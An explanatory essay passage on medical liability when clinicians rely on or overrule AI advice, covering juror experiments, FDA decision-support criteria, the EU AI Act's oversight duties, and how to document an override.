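The problem is starker for radiologists because everyone can still examine the scan afterwards. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study led by Michael Bernstein in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

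Just over 56% sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" and suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right.

Jurors were more sympathetic to the radiologist when they were told about the AI's errors. Among those who read that the AI had also missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from a half to a third when they were given its false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. This is slightly odd, since agreement from an AI that misses bleeds is weaker support for the radiologist. Perhaps jurors took the figure as a sign that some bleeds are easy to miss.

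A radiologist sued for overruling a correct AI alarm would want jurors to know how many alarms are false, because the jury would otherwise hear only about the one that was right. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, residents missed 12 bleeds on emergency brain scans. The AI flagged six of those bleeds but also raised 101 false alarms, often over thickened membranes or calcium deposits. If the residents correctly read all 101 of those scans as clear, an alarm that contradicted a resident was right in only 6 of 107 cases, or about 6%. Residents should still look again after every alarm, because a second look is quick and a missed bleed can kill. But a resident who looked again and still saw nothing would usually have been right.

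Jurors also seem to care about how the radiologist worked. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* is a follow-up study that appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026, according to Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Its 282 participants judged another brain-bleed case, in which the AI flagged the bleed but the radiologist reported none. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Of the participants told that the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already on screen, 75% sided with the patient, compared with 53% of those told that he had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

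The second reading did not help this patient. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading every scan twice takes longer but should reduce liability when a radiologist misses something. Earlier experiments gave only weak evidence that committing to an answer first makes doctors more accurate. The evidence that the practice will help a hospital in court is therefore stronger than the evidence that it will help patients.

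Clinicians worry about disagreeing with AI advice even before any lawsuit. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, psychiatrists discussed what would happen if a suicide-risk tool flagged a patient whom they then judged to be safe. The worry can fade with use. Radiologists at a British hospital, interviewed for *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, were at first slightly wary of disagreeing with software that prioritised chest X-rays. They soon became comfortable overruling it, partly because they could see the patient's history and earlier images, which the software had no access to.

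### The American test of independent review

Interpretability has a direct legal consequence in the United States. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, some decision support is not a medical device, so its developers don't need the FDA's permission to sell it. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from an electrocardiograph.
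2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA issued its current guidance on these criteria, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January, replacing a version from 6 January. For the fourth criterion, it recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended patients and the inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested it, on what data and with what results. The output should alert the professional to relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values.

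The guidance does not require an interpretable model. It lists machine learning among the methods a developer might describe, and applies the same standard to proprietary software. A list of SHAP values or a fluent written explanation would not meet that standard without information about the data and the validation.

Many systems can't qualify, however well they explain their recommendations. Software that puts a heat map on an X-ray fails the first criterion because it analyses an image. A sepsis alarm would probably fail the fourth, because the FDA considers that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. The FDA also warns that automation bias increases under time pressure. In one of its examples, it doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that predicts heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure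 and a blood test, but it still actively oversees a version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

The FDA's January revision kept many existing policies, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), although FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented it as cutting unnecessary regulation. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) highlights an important change for software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. The FDA still counts this software as a device, but won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A language model that names one diagnosis from a patient's symptoms and blood tests could therefore reach clinicians without FDA review.

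The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible. The FDA says that some developers may need to test usability, but it doesn't ask every developer to show that professionals catch wrong advice. Since explanations often fail to expose errors, software could meet the criterion and still mislead its users. If a patient sues, the developer can also use the exemption to argue that it designed the software on the understanding that the doctor would use her own judgement.

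From January 2025, a separate American rule required developers of certified health-record software to show clinicians and other users facts about the predictive models the developers supply, such as the training data and test results. In December 2025, the federal health department proposed removing that requirement.

### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act takes the opposite approach. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent, and being transparent does not exempt them from regulation. *Article 13* requires enough transparency for the organisation using a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation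 bias.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk AI systems to follow the systems' instructions, assign competent people to oversee them, monitor how they work, and keep logs for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, enacted the postponement that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as sorting emergency patients. For AI in medical devices, which includes most diagnostic software, Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the date as 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) records the industry's disappointment that medical devices remained subject to these requirements.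 The industry had wanted a single set of rules under existing device law.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until the others are published, developers have no official benchmark for how much transparency is enough.

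The AI Act may also place the duty concerning automation bias on the wrong party. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, doctors need enough time to act on a provider's on-screen warning, and only the hospital can give them that time.

### Who should answer for the AI's errors?

The Federation of State Medical Boards, the association of the US bodies that license and discipline physicians, gives physicians final responsibility for using AI. Its April 2024 policy, quoted in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), states that they "should be held accountable for any harms that occur". The policy accepts that physicians may be unable to explain exactly how a complex system reached its output, but still requires them to interpret the output and justify their decisions.

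Ashoo, a physician, objects that doctors may not be able to do the checking this policy assumes. In a September 2026 study, junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians found none. The junior clinicians did no better when the stakes were higher. In the trial that planted errors in advice to physicians trained in AI, those who saw the faulty advice scored 76%, compared with 90% for the others.

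Citations only partly solve the problem. Ashoo distinguishes checking that a source exists and contains the claim, which is easy, from checking that the AI understood the source and that the conclusion follows for the particular patient. A doctor who checks all of this has nearly repeated the original work, which removes much of the reason for using AI.

There are still good arguments for the policy. Of everyone involved, only the doctor examines the patient and could have noticed the swollen calf. Patients also need an identifiable person to answer to them. Sánchez notes that unassisted reasoning belongs to a particular licensed clinician, whereas with AI, accountability is spread across developers, hospitals and users. If each could blame the others, the patient might get an answer from none of them. A doctor who knew she would never be liable for following AI advice might also check it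 less.

These arguments justify holding a doctor responsible only for what she could reasonably have noticed, whereas the boards' wording suggests she is responsible for every harm. Suppose an AI makes 50 serious errors in 1,000 answers, and clinicians catch 16% of those errors, so eight are caught and 42 get through. Doubling the clinicians' detection rate would reduce the 42 to 34, while halving the AI's errors would reduce it to 21. The junior clinicians' results may not apply to senior doctors or newer models. But wherever clinicians catch few errors, pressure on the developer to make fewer will protect patients better than pressure on the doctor to catch more.

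Hospitals can also pool their records to find faults that no individual doctor could find. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that performed poorly when outside researchers tested it, a problem that routine use hadn't revealed. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would rank the patient with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

It therefore makes sense to divide responsibility according to who could have prevented the error. The developer should answer for a model that it never tested on patients over 80, and the hospital for continuing to use one that its own records showed to be failing. The doctor should answer for following a sepsis alarm without examining the patient. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured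 sharing it with the manufacturer. Shefali Patil, a management researcher, argues in Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* that AI is now "shifting liability onto physicians", who have to interpret it flawlessly even though its creators can't fully explain it.

### Explanations as evidence

Sharing responsibility requires a way to find out what went wrong. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, warns that opaque systems make it hard to establish what caused an error, and therefore whether the physician or the developer was negligent. This is one of the stronger arguments for requiring explanations, but what caused an error and who was negligent are separate questions.

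To judge whether a doctor acted reasonably, a court needs to know what she saw. The explanation on her screen is good evidence of that, whether or not it accurately described how the AI reached its advice. It may help her case if it gave three sound reasons to suspect sepsis. But if the screen showed a lactate of 36, or a heat map that highlighted a collarbone instead of a lung, it may hurt her case, because the fault will look obvious to jurors who already know the outcome. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, similar heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from biased advice, so a fair court would ask whether ordinary doctors notice such faults in practice.

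The other question is why the software gave wrong advice. Explanations can help answer this only if they are faithful. A more direct method is to rerun the same version of the model with the lactate corrected to 3.6. If the alarm disappears, the typing error caused it. This works even if nobody can interpret the model, as long as the hospital has kept the model and the original inputs. Asking a language model months later why it gave its advice would show much less, because it would write a new explanation. In the EU, a 2024 directive on defective products helps patients who can't show why the software was wrong. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

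### Recording an override

According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals permanently keep the AI's findings on the image. If the radiologist's reason for disagreeing isn't stored as well, a court will see the AI's correct warning and no sign that anyone considered it. The table shows a useful record for the woman with the swollen calf.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The doctor's own view before she sees the advice | 14:10. Clot in the lung about as likely as sepsis. |
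| The advice as it appeared, with the software version and inputs | 14:12. Sepsis risk 62%. Main factor: lactate 3.6. |
| Her reason for disagreeing | Swollen left calf, which the software didn't have. Clear chest X-ray. Difficult blood draw. |
| How she checked | Lactate repeated. Scan ordered for a clot. |
| What she did, and when she will reconsider | Antibiotics started. Review at 16:00 with the scan result. |
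| What happened | Added once the diagnosis is known. |

The software can fill in the second row automatically, and the times show that the doctor didn't invent her reasons after a lawsuit began. Her reason for disagreeing has to be specific. A menu option such as "clinical judgement" would be quicker to select, but a court or the hospital's reviewers would learn nothing about this patient from it. The hospital should keep the first two rows even when the doctor agrees with the AI, because following wrong advice can also lead to a claim.

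The juror experiments didn't test written reasons, so nobody knows how much such a note would help in court. The nearest evidence is the 22-point difference between the radiologist who read the scan before seeing the AI's result and the one who didn't. A jury can credit a doctor for reading the scan first only if there is proof, and the EU requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is less time than patients usually have to sue.
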